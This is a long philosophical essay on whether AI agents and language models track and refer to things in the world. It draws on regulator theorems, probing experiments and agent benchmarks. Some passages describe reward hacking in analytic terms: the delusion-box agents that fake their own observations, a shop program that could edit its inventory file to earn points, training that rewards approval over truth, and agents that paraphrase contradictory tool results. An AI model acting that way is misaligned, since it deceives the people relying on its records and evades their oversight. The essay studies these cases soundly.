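*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) says Conant and Ashby's paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In the shop example, h, the mapping from the system's state to the regulator's action, copies the number sold onto the order form. The program counts as a model of the customers even though nothing in it reconstructs how they behave. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, while real controllers have to infer it from partial evidence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that h can be constant, so a network that orders twelve cans every Monday counts as a model of the customers for as long as they buy twelve.

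Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Information arrives in two batches, and the regulator has to keep something from the first until it sees the second. It keeps only as much as it needs to make the best possible decisions. Depending on the second batch, it may face many different problems. Under these conditions, what the regulator keeps must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first batch.

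For example, suppose the program reads the morning's sales records and then deletes them, leaving itself a short note. In the afternoon a customer asks for a can. Selling one earns £1 and breaking a promise costs £4, so the program should accept only if the chance that a can is left exceeds 80%. Records that make the chance 60% must therefore lead to a different note from records that make it 90%. Two sets of records that both make it 90% should lead to the same note, because recording the difference would waste space. If the prices can vary enough, the note has to record the probability itself.

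That is a model in the ordinary sense, but the conditions are strict. A program with enough disk space could keep every record and form no estimate until somebody asked for one.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A world model is, roughly, internal structure that encodes the state of an environment or how actions change it. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now use the term for anything from predictors of an environment's dynamics to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that an environment moves from one state to another when the agent takes a given action. They prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can recover such an estimate from its choices alone.

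They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, where the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions and always sees which state it is in. Its goals can consist of several sub-goals in sequence, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one succeeds at least 72% of the time.

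The method offers the agent bets. Suppose the delivery robot uses a lift that comes 70% of the time when the robot presses the button. An investigator who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to try the button ten times and lets it choose between two goals, that the lift comes at most r times or that it comes more than r times. The robot can't influence the lift, so it does best by pursuing the likelier goal, and the investigator can tell from its moves which one it is pursuing. The chance of "more than r" is 65% when r is 6 but only 38% when r is 7, so a perfect robot switches goals between these values. From the switch alone, the investigator can infer that the lift comes between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred tries, she could narrow this to a range of about one percentage point.

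An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues give the following bound on the error in the recovered estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points. With δ at 0.9, the same guarantee requires goals of depth 1,801. So even an agent that fails most of the time must have learned an accurate model if it meets that standard on deep enough goals.

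The guarantee is weak for rare events. With n at 201 and δ at 0.1, the estimated probability of an event that happens 1% of the time has an error bound of just over one percentage point, so the agent's choices may not show whether the event ever happens. This matters for reference maintenance because swapped USB sticks and miswired leads are also rare.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. If one lift button works 70% of the time and another 20%, such an agent only needs to know which works more often, and it would press the same button if the figures were 90% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract informative estimates of such probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

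They tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partly observed settings and to less general agents. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent across the whole range of goals, its choices can fit several environments. Those choices are most informative about bottlenecks, the steps where capable agents tend to be close to optimal.

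This is the strongest argument that competence requires a model, but the original theorem leaves out most of the problems that reference maintenance is meant to solve. The agent always sees which state it is in, so it never has to work this out, and the probabilities never change, so its model cannot go out of date. The theorem shows that a capable agent has learned how the lift behaves, but a robot could know this perfectly and still lose track of which floor it is on.

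### Beliefs that an observer can supply

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result about far more systems, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. An observer decides what to treat as the agent, what to treat as its environment, and which combined states of the two are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that the pair never leaves once in it. The theorem is that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

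Even a thermostat can be interpreted as having beliefs. Suppose it switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 23, and the room warms or cools by one degree at each step. The thermostat and room then cycle through six combinations: heating on at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, and heating off at 23, 22 or 21. An observer can say that while the heating is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 20, 21 or 22. After another step of heating, it should expect 21, 22 or 23. If the sensor reads 23, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief is that the room is at 21, 22 or 23. The reading implies that the room is at exactly 23, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information.

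Under this definition, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, whose beliefs change with every clue. They conclude that attributing a model to a system isn't always useful, and that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

The observer's freedom also leaves open what the beliefs it attributes to the thermostat are about. The theorem requires only that the thermostat would regulate an environment if placed in one, so those beliefs need not be about the environment it is in. If a tank of oil would warm and cool just as the room does, an observer may interpret the thermostat on the wall as having beliefs about oil.

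### A model that nobody uses

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose a stranger records a delivery driver's routes for a year and works out which roads are slow. The driver may know this too, or she may just be following a list from her employer. The list encodes the speeds of the roads because somebody once measured them, but the stranger extracted them from her routes.

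One way to tell whether a system tracks the world is to see how it responds when something changes. If a bridge closes, a driver with a map changes one fact and all her routes across the bridge change with it, while a driver with a list of routes needs somebody to rewrite each one that crosses the bridge. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by altering one internal state and checking whether the network behaves as though the world had changed. They have tried this with the world models found inside language models.

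A model that passes this test may still not refer to the roads. The probabilities that fit one building's lift also fit any other lift that behaves the same way, including a simulated one, so the distality problem and the other puzzles about content remain even when the model is accurate. The method also recovers the actual environment's probabilities, not what the agent takes them to be. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover the agent's own model of the environment, even if it is wrong, but only by assuming that the agent has one and acts nearly optimally according to it. A sceptic about reference would dispute that assumption.

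### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. He calls this view psychologism. It doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they had talked and traded with us for years and then turned out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours.

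Block criticizes the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He points out that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considers a stricter standard, which requires a system to be able to reply sensibly to anything a person might type.

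His machine meets this standard by looking up its replies in a list of every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list whose opening matches the exchange so far and gives the next reply from it. It can do this for an hour on any subject without reasoning about anything.

A table of this kind could also run the shop. Suppose a camera reports between 0 and 20 cans once an hour for 84 hours, and the table lists the right response to every possible sequence of readings. If the count jumps from 12 to 19 without a delivery, the listed response might be to take another picture. Whoever wrote the table made the comparison in advance, so the program would seem to be checking its own error without ever comparing two values. Richens and colleagues' theorem would not distinguish the table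 from a program that plans, because the theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside.

Nobody could build this table, because it would need about 10¹¹¹ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that kept only the latest count would need 21 internal states. A system of realistic size has to summarise its past, and the more varied its tasks, the more relevant information about the world its summary must preserve. Block's machine therefore shows that competent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee internal tracking, but it gives much less reason to doubt that competence is good evidence of tracking in systems people can actually build.

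### When the surroundings hardly change

A small device can also do without tracking if its surroundings barely vary. For example, the network with its fixed Monday order can do without it while sales hold steady. Conant and Ashby make the related point that a system whose statistics change needs a regulator whose model changes too.

Such a device is a problem only for accounts of agency based solely on a system's past behaviour. A test that changes the surroundings, as some formal measures of agency require, would soon expose it. But no such test could distinguish Block's machine from a person during the hour its list covers, because the list includes a response to anything the tester might type.

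### The delusion box

A system can also track something closely and yet pursue its observations rather than the states of the world that normally cause them. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment and can rewrite whatever the agent is about to observe. The agent programs the box through its actions and learns from experience how likely such a box is to exist. The paper considers four idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

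| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it observes | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as soon as possible, observations that count as success | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
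| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No, because its own signals teach it nothing new |

They calculate when the first agent would give in. Rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent gives probability P to the existence of the box, and it expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), since a world without a box might pay the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, once

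P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.8 from honest work starts by the time it is 83% sure that there is a box, while one that expects only 0.2 starts by the time it is 56% sure.

The goal-seeking agent can turn to the box at a much lower P, because success loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

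The knowledge-seeking agent is designed to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Observations it wrote itself give it no information about what lies beyond the box, so using the box all the time would defeat its purpose. Ring and Orseau present these results more as arguments than as rigorous proofs, and the result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an ideal version that already knows its true environment. They conclude that the other three agents are interested in the environment only as a means to "some inner value".

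The shop program could have the same fault. Suppose it earns a point for every hour the inventory file lists twelve cans. Until it discovers that it can edit the file, it counts cans and orders more, just as a program whose goal was a full shelf would. We couldn't tell the two programs apart by watching during that time. We would have to give it a chance to make the file differ from the shelf, and see which one it kept at twelve.

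A system that pursues a reading instead of the thing it measures may still track the world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's own code. In a special case where the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward but still receives other information, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It has to watch for anything that could change its code and so end its rewards. Such an agent might keep a very accurate picture of its surroundings, even though its ultimate goal is not out there. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must give up the predictable signal to watch for danger.

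One proposed remedy is to define the agent's goal over its model of the environment instead of over its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes this as the natural way to avoid the problem. A shop program built this way would check whether, according to its current model, an action would put cans on the shelf. Editing the file would not, so the program would have no reason to do it. But the program can still fail if its model is wrong. The same article gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The remedy also assumes that the model refers to the shelf, without explaining what makes it do so.

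### Games and simulations

Butlin counts a program that learned to play Atari games from the score as an agent, whatever its internal states refer to. What they refer to can be unclear, because the objects in a video game exist only inside a computer. Suppose the program plays a game in which it has to hit a ball with a bat, and one of its internal states varies with the ball's position. That state might refer to the ball, to the numbers in memory that determine the ball's position, or to nothing, since there is no real ball.

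The program can be wrong about something even though the computer contains no round piece of rubber. If it misjudges where the ball will arrive, it misses and loses the point, whether or not anyone is watching. Shea's theory would explain the program's successes by a match between its internal state and the ball's position in the game, which is enough for the state to have content. Similarly, the 20 states in Richens and colleagues' experiment existed only in a computer, but their method could still get the probabilities of moving between those states right or wrong.

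The pixels on the screen are a poor candidate for what the program's state refers to. If the ball passes behind a wall and the program moves the bat to where the ball will come out, the state has tracked something the screen didn't show.

The memory cells are harder to rule out, because on any one machine the ball's position is the content of certain cells. But if someone copies the game to a machine that stores the position in different cells and in another format, the program plays just as well. The ball still moves the same way and bounces off the same things. "The ball" is therefore a better description of what the state tracks. Similarly, a person who points to a chair is not pointing to a particular list of atoms, though the chair consists of them.

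A program that moves from a simulation to the real world is a harder case. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot's controller in a simulated building and then install it in the robot. On a theory that ties content to training, the controller's states are at first about the simulated corridors, because only those affected its rewards. They come to be about the real corridors only after feedback from the real building. But the states have derived reference to the real corridors from the start, because the engineers chose the simulation for its resemblance to the building. Virgo and colleagues' interpretation allows either answer.

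Being in a simulation is different from using a delusion box, although neither provides inputs from a physical shelf or ball. The ball in the game follows the game's rules regardless of the program's goals, so the program can be wrong about the ball and learn from its mistakes. A delusion box shows an agent whatever the agent has set it to show, so the agent has almost nothing to be wrong about.

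## Do language models refer to things in the world?

A chatbot is trained on text that people wrote about cans, cities and dead mathematicians, and it receives more text in conversation. It does not act on the things it writes about, whereas a program that plays a video game acts on the objects in the game. Whether a chatbot's words refer to things in the world is a separate question from whether its internal states do, because the words might refer even if the states do not. The words in a printed railway timetable, for example, refer to trains, although nothing in the paper represents a train the way a driver's thoughts do.

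### How a name reaches its bearer

On an older view of names, "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it, such as "the teacher of Alexander". Saul Kripke argued that people often refer to someone without knowing any description that fits. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, retells some of the examples. A person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when saying so, and says something false about him. Someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta can still report that the others were talking about Botticelli.

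Kripke's alternative is the causal-historical theory. Someone first gives a name to a person or thing, and later speakers learn the name from earlier ones. The name still refers to that original person or thing, even if the latest speaker doesn't know who or what it was.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has used it for. Putnam also pointed out that speakers defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, because "beech"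 refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

### Can a model inherit reference from text?

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this theory to language models. It begins with ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, because Gödel proved the theorem. The ants' tracks are not about anybody, but Luke's message is about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

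Luke would still refer to Peano even if Peano's contemporaries had called him something else and historians had renamed him later. So Luke's reference does not depend on knowing Peano as the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano".

Suppose that a model trains on the sentence Luke read and later produces it. A sceptic can argue that models receive only form (symbols and their arrangement), which does not determine what the symbols refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form does not determine reference, but they deny that models receive only form. The text a model learns from has a history that connects "Peano" to Peano. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, whose guess about it is mistaken.

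Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether a model belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. They think models such as ChatGPT look more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to settle the question. One reason for doubt is that a member of the community must intend to use its words as the others do. This could be an implicit intention to go along with the community's usage, which small children seem to have long before they can describe it. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have the implicit intention.

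Their final example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves, which he gradually learns to use well. When he writes about Peano, most people would say he refers to Peano, so isolation alone does not prevent reference. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and we naturally assume he wants to get out. As a human being, he presumably has the implicit intention that is in doubt for models, so his case is much better evidence about isolation than about systems that may lack intentions altogether.

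### Koch's chain and Wheeler's designers

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues more firmly that models belong to Kripke's chains, and that they use names and kind terms (words for kinds of thing, such as "tiger") with their usual reference. As Wheeler reports the argument, engineers build models to apply words as they are applied in the training texts, so a name keeps its referent when a model starts using it.

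Wheeler objects that training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as statements about anything. He compares this with counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where it makes no difference that Kant was trying to say something. The comparison is not quite fair, because counting "and" discards nearly everything in a book, while a trained model retains enough about how people use "Peano" to continue using the name in new sentences. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is probably no better evidence than the public documents behind it.

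Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's names refer, because of what its designers intended. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends automatic messages for "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to one of them, because the customer meant himself when he filled in the form and the bank designed its system to preserve that reference. Similarly, a thermostat's display can state the temperature truly without having any intentions, because its makers designed it to do so. Language models were designed to give true and relevant answers, and he holds that this gives the names in those answers their reference. An accidental duplicate of a model, like Swampman, would not state any truths.

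The bank has a record for each Samuel, but a model's designers have never heard of most of the people it mentions. Wheeler suggests that the model handles names through detailed descriptions, roughly as the older theory said people do. That brings back the problem of Luke. If every text in the training data credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the descriptions attached to "Peano" would pick out Gödel. Wheeler could answer that the designers want "Peano" to mean what it means to everyone else. But then the human chain determines the referent, and the designers' intention only explains why the model is entitled to use that chain.

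Neither account easily explains names that a model invents. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to name her new blend of tea, and it suggests "Harbour Dusk" and then explains how to brew Harbour Dusk. No earlier text connects the name with the tea. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use such novel reference to challenge the view that models, like libraries, only pass on meaning that people have already put into text. One response is that the model has something like an intention to name the tea. A more cautious response is that the customer names it by accepting the suggestion, but this is harder to defend if the model uses the name before any person has seen it.

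### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus argument (2020) seems to support the opposite conclusion. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells it. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It can send the signals for "coconut" at suitable moments, but it seems to mean nothing by them.

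Bender and Koller expected the castaways to detect the octopus when somebody asked how to build, say, a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they accept that the castaways might never detect it. Bender and Koller's main concern, however, was that the octopus has no communicative intention.

The argument is compatible with a causal-historical theory of words. The octopus learned the signal for "coconut" from people who used it for coconuts, so the signal could refer to coconuts even though the octopus has no idea what they are. Luke does not know who Peano was either, but unlike the octopus, he knows that he is using a name.

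Suppose one castaway asks whether any coconuts are left on the other beach. Before the cable was cut, the answer depended on somebody looking. Now the octopus replies "yes, about twelve" because answers like that usually follow such questions. The word "coconuts" may refer as well as it did before, but the number twelve is no longer connected to how many coconuts are on the beach.

### What inherited reference contributes to agency

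The weakest requirement on an agent is that its states track the world. Inherited reference meets at most this requirement, and sometimes fails even that. Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him, so a word can refer to the right thing without conveying any accurate information. When a model's statements about Peano are accurate, this is largely because historians checked documents and other writers corrected mistakes. Speakers and experts also keep the word "beech" referring to beeches.

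A chain of speakers is also of limited use for referring to the particular things an agent deals with. The shop program can inherit a word for cans from millions of pages of text, but no chain in those pages leads to the cans now on this shop's shelf. "Twelve cans in stock" is about those cans only because of where the program writes it and what the program uses it for.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that models could meet the strongest requirement, ownership, merely by becoming more capable. He argues that only people enforce the correctness of a model's output, take responsibility for it and give it standing in a conversation. To make a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge it and hold it to account. He says no behavioural evidence could show that a system has this position, though he leaves open whether future institutions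 might grant it. His account describes well who is answerable when a chatbot gives bad advice. It does not establish whether the chatbot has internal states about anything, since a battery meter can detect an error in its own count without anybody holding it responsible.

### Five things people mean by "grounding"

Internal states need a different theory, because no community uses a network's activity as a word for anything. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the classic statement of the difficulty. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so each string of symbols leads only to more strings. Harnad raised the problem for programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem applies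 to them, and call it the vector grounding problem.

They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding.

| Kind | What it connects | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored sights, sounds or movements | What the stored sights and sounds are about |
| Relational | A word and other words | Why the network of words fits our world and not another |
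| Communicative | Different speakers' understanding of an exchange | How the speakers' own states have content |
| Epistemic | A word and entries in a store of knowledge | What the entries are about |

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider referential grounding central because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, or assume that some representations already have content. A thought experiment shows how it differs from sensorimotor grounding. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds from the last few. The network would link the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would still only predict recordings. Although its data would contain far more information about the world than text does, that would not by itself make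 its states about footballs.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the vector grounding problem but thinks the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relations between words a larger role in the solution. On its account, people's use of words to refer leaves traces in how words relate to one another, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. This explains how information about the world could reach a network that has received only text, but not how one of the network's states could misrepresent something, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière add a second condition.

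### Training on human judgements

Their two conditions come from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about a thing, and it must have been selected because it carries that information. They argue that models can meet the first condition through text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model adds one more link to this chain of testimony, although, unlike people, it depends on testimony for everything.

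Selection is harder to establish, because a model trained to predict the next word succeeds when it predicts the right one, whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model answers each of a set of questions several times, and workers rank the answers by standards such as truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, its function is to carry information about the world, and the model misrepresents something when that state leads it to say something false.

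Whether this works depends on what the training rewards. Suppose the workers are right about 95 of 100 questions and rank answers by what they believe. A model that always gave the true answer would please them 95 times, while one that matched their opinions would please them every time. Shea's test would then favour what the workers think over the truth, as with the clerk who counted a carton as one can. The reward model adds a further step, because it scores the language model by predicting the workers' rankings.

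The fly was a better candidate than the dark patch on the frog's retina because only flies feed the frog. This training rewards the model for approval, so by the same reasoning approval is a better candidate than the facts. That holds even if, as a defender can reply, the facts explain most of the rewards because the workers looked things up and their opinions are mostly right. The defender's argument is stronger where the reward depends directly on the outcome. If engineers reward a model for writing software only when the software runs correctly, the model gains nothing from code that merely looks right to a reviewer.

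Coelho Mollo and Millière also considered whether examples in a prompt could be enough. A prompt might pair names of colours with the amounts of red, green and blue light that produce them, then ask for the amounts that produce cyan. The answer can be right or wrong about the colour, and the model works out the task from the examples without any change to its weights. They count this as a temporary form of learning. It is a weaker case than fine-tuning because the model's states disappear once the answer is finished, which makes it harder to say that anything selected them for this task.

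Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Why should a language model's states have content if a controller's do not? Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have states with content. This would be only a small problem for their view, since they say that such content requires neither understanding nor a mind. It would be a bigger problem for someone who wanted to use content to show that a model is an agent.

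### Reading a map out of a network

Researchers often use a probe to find out what information a network's states carry. A probe is a small additional program that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. For example, researchers can record the activity that each of several hundred city names produces, train the probe on most of these recordings and the cities' coordinates, and test how well it predicts the coordinates of the rest. If it does much better than chance, the activity contains information about location.

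Most of the early evidence concerned places and colours, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several of the experiments. Liétard and colleagues (2021) tested whether models encoded the coordinates of cities and countries and which countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) later extended such tests to the dates of historical events. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a linear conversion could match the internal layout of one kind with that of the other.

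Patel and Pavlick (2022) used prompts rather than probes. They drew small worlds out of text characters, with one special character whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". After a few examples, the largest model they tested, GPT-3, could apply related words that the examples had not included, even when they rotated the world. This matters for reference because the relations among "north", "east" and "south" stay the same when the world turns, so the model needed the examples in the prompt, and not just those relations, to determine which way was north.

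Structural correspondence alone does not show what internal states are about, because the same structure can match many things. Suppose three internal states have low, medium and high activity. Their order matches three cities from south to north, but it matches three children by height just as well. Adding states and relations reduces the number of possible matches but does not show that the states are about any of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and claim only that structural correspondence can contribute to reference when the right causes and history are also present.

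Probes can find information that a network does not use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare them to equipment that can work out from the ripples on a pond which word somebody threw in, in the form of block letters. The ripples carry the information, but the pond does nothing with it. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the fact it is supposed to detect. To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to alter that state and see whether the output changes.

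### Changing the map

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Probes could still read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using the information the probes had found.

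Coelho Mollo and Millière think such results support the more tentative claim that prediction alone can sometimes give states a function concerning something beyond the text. The network's states track the board because this helps the network predict the next move. But a game like Othello is a favourable case, since the position fully determines which moves are legal. What people write about a city depends on much more than its location, and training on text also rewards a model for repeating their mistakes.

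Later experiments showed that a network can predict well without a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained one on turn-by-turn records of taxi journeys in New York. The turns it proposed were nearly always possible, but the street map implied by its choices included streets that do not exist, and its directions became much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. In 2025 they trained another network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity and implied different laws for different samples.

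The theorem on extracting world models does not rule this out, because it assumes success at a wide range of goals, and a network that fails at detours does not meet that assumption. The taxi network may still refer to New York's streets. A badly drawn map of New York is still a map of New York, and its false streets are mistakes only because it is a map of that city. But the result makes it harder to argue that the network succeeds because particular internal states match the streets. If the network relies on many local regularities about which turn tends to follow which, its states may be about those regularities instead.

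Researchers also have to choose which concepts to test for. A probe for latitude tests only for latitude, so it cannot reveal that the network divides up the world in some other way. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have states whose content matches no human concept, because models' training differs so much from human learning. Changing such a state would still affect the output, and researchers could describe that effect correctly while being wrong about the state's content.

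None of these experiments tests whether a network keeps its map up to date. Suppose a probe shows that a model's states encode the location of a town's railway station, and changing those states changes the directions the model gives. If the town moves the station, the model will keep sending people to the old one, because its weights no longer change. The model may give correct directions for the rest of a conversation if a user pastes in the new address, but then the user has noticed and corrected the error.

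## Do language agents keep track of the world while they act?

Unlike the chatbot that kept sending people to the old station, a language agent can look up the new address. But it may not look, or may not notice that what it finds contradicts what it wrote an hour earlier. Sometimes people or other software do the checking for it.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose the shop program's notes list twelve cans. In the morning the scaffold runs a command that reads yesterday's sales and adds the result, "3 sold", to the context, which is the text the model receives as input. The model continues this text by calculating that nine cans remain and writing commands to save "9 cans" in the notes and to email an order for three more. The scaffold runs both commands and adds the outcomes ("note saved", "email sent") to the context, and the next cycle starts from that context.

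The program never checks the shelf during this cycle. If a thief took two cans in the night, the notes are wrong by two and will stay wrong however carefully the program subtracts its sales. The notes work like the battery meter's running count. To correct them, the program needs something like the meter's voltage reading, such as a photograph of the shelf.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the loop as using a lasting record of the task and environment, and a working copy for the current step. The agent reads the working copy from the record, revises it when an observation contradicts it, and writes the revision back. Either the revision or the writing back can fail. According to Upreti and colleagues, current agents can paraphrase a contradictory tool result until it agrees with what the context already contains. For example, if the photograph showed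 seven cans, the program might write that the other two were probably in the storeroom. The lasting record is also scattered across prompts, weights, databases and the scaffold's code, so an error corrected in one place may remain in another.

All five working parts of reference maintenance have a place in this loop, and several parties can contribute to each.

| Part | Where it sits | Model | Scaffold | User | Developer |
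|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Tool results and messages | Decides when to look | Runs the tool and returns the result | Reports what she sees | Chooses the tools |
| Carrying on without it | Context, notes and files | Writes notes and estimates what has changed | Stores notes and drops old text | May keep her own records | Sets how much text the model receives |
| Detecting error | Comparison of a new result with a note | Notices a mismatch | Blocks an order that breaks a rule | Complains that her cans never came | Writes the rules and checklists |
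| Correcting | Revised notes and plans | Rewrites the note or looks again | Updates the stock list when goods arrive | Supplies the right figure | Repairs the program |
| Standard | The task and its wording | Interprets the task | Applies fixed tests of success | Wants real cans | Says what the records are for |

The battery meter takes readings on a schedule, but a language model usually decides when to use a tool, so the agent may never use a good signal that is available to it.

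### A delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well agents cope with this over a long run in a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers on the web, orders by email, sets prices, and directs a second agent that stands in for a human helper and stocks the machine. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, weather and the day of the week.

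The model received at most the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of storage. Each model ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who had never seen the task and worked on it for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

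The failures usually began with a wholesaler's email that gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the helper reported that there was nothing to stock. The agent had acted on a prediction, as the super-sunflower does when a tree blocks the sun, and then received a clear sign that the prediction was wrong. To recover, it only had to check storage again that evening.

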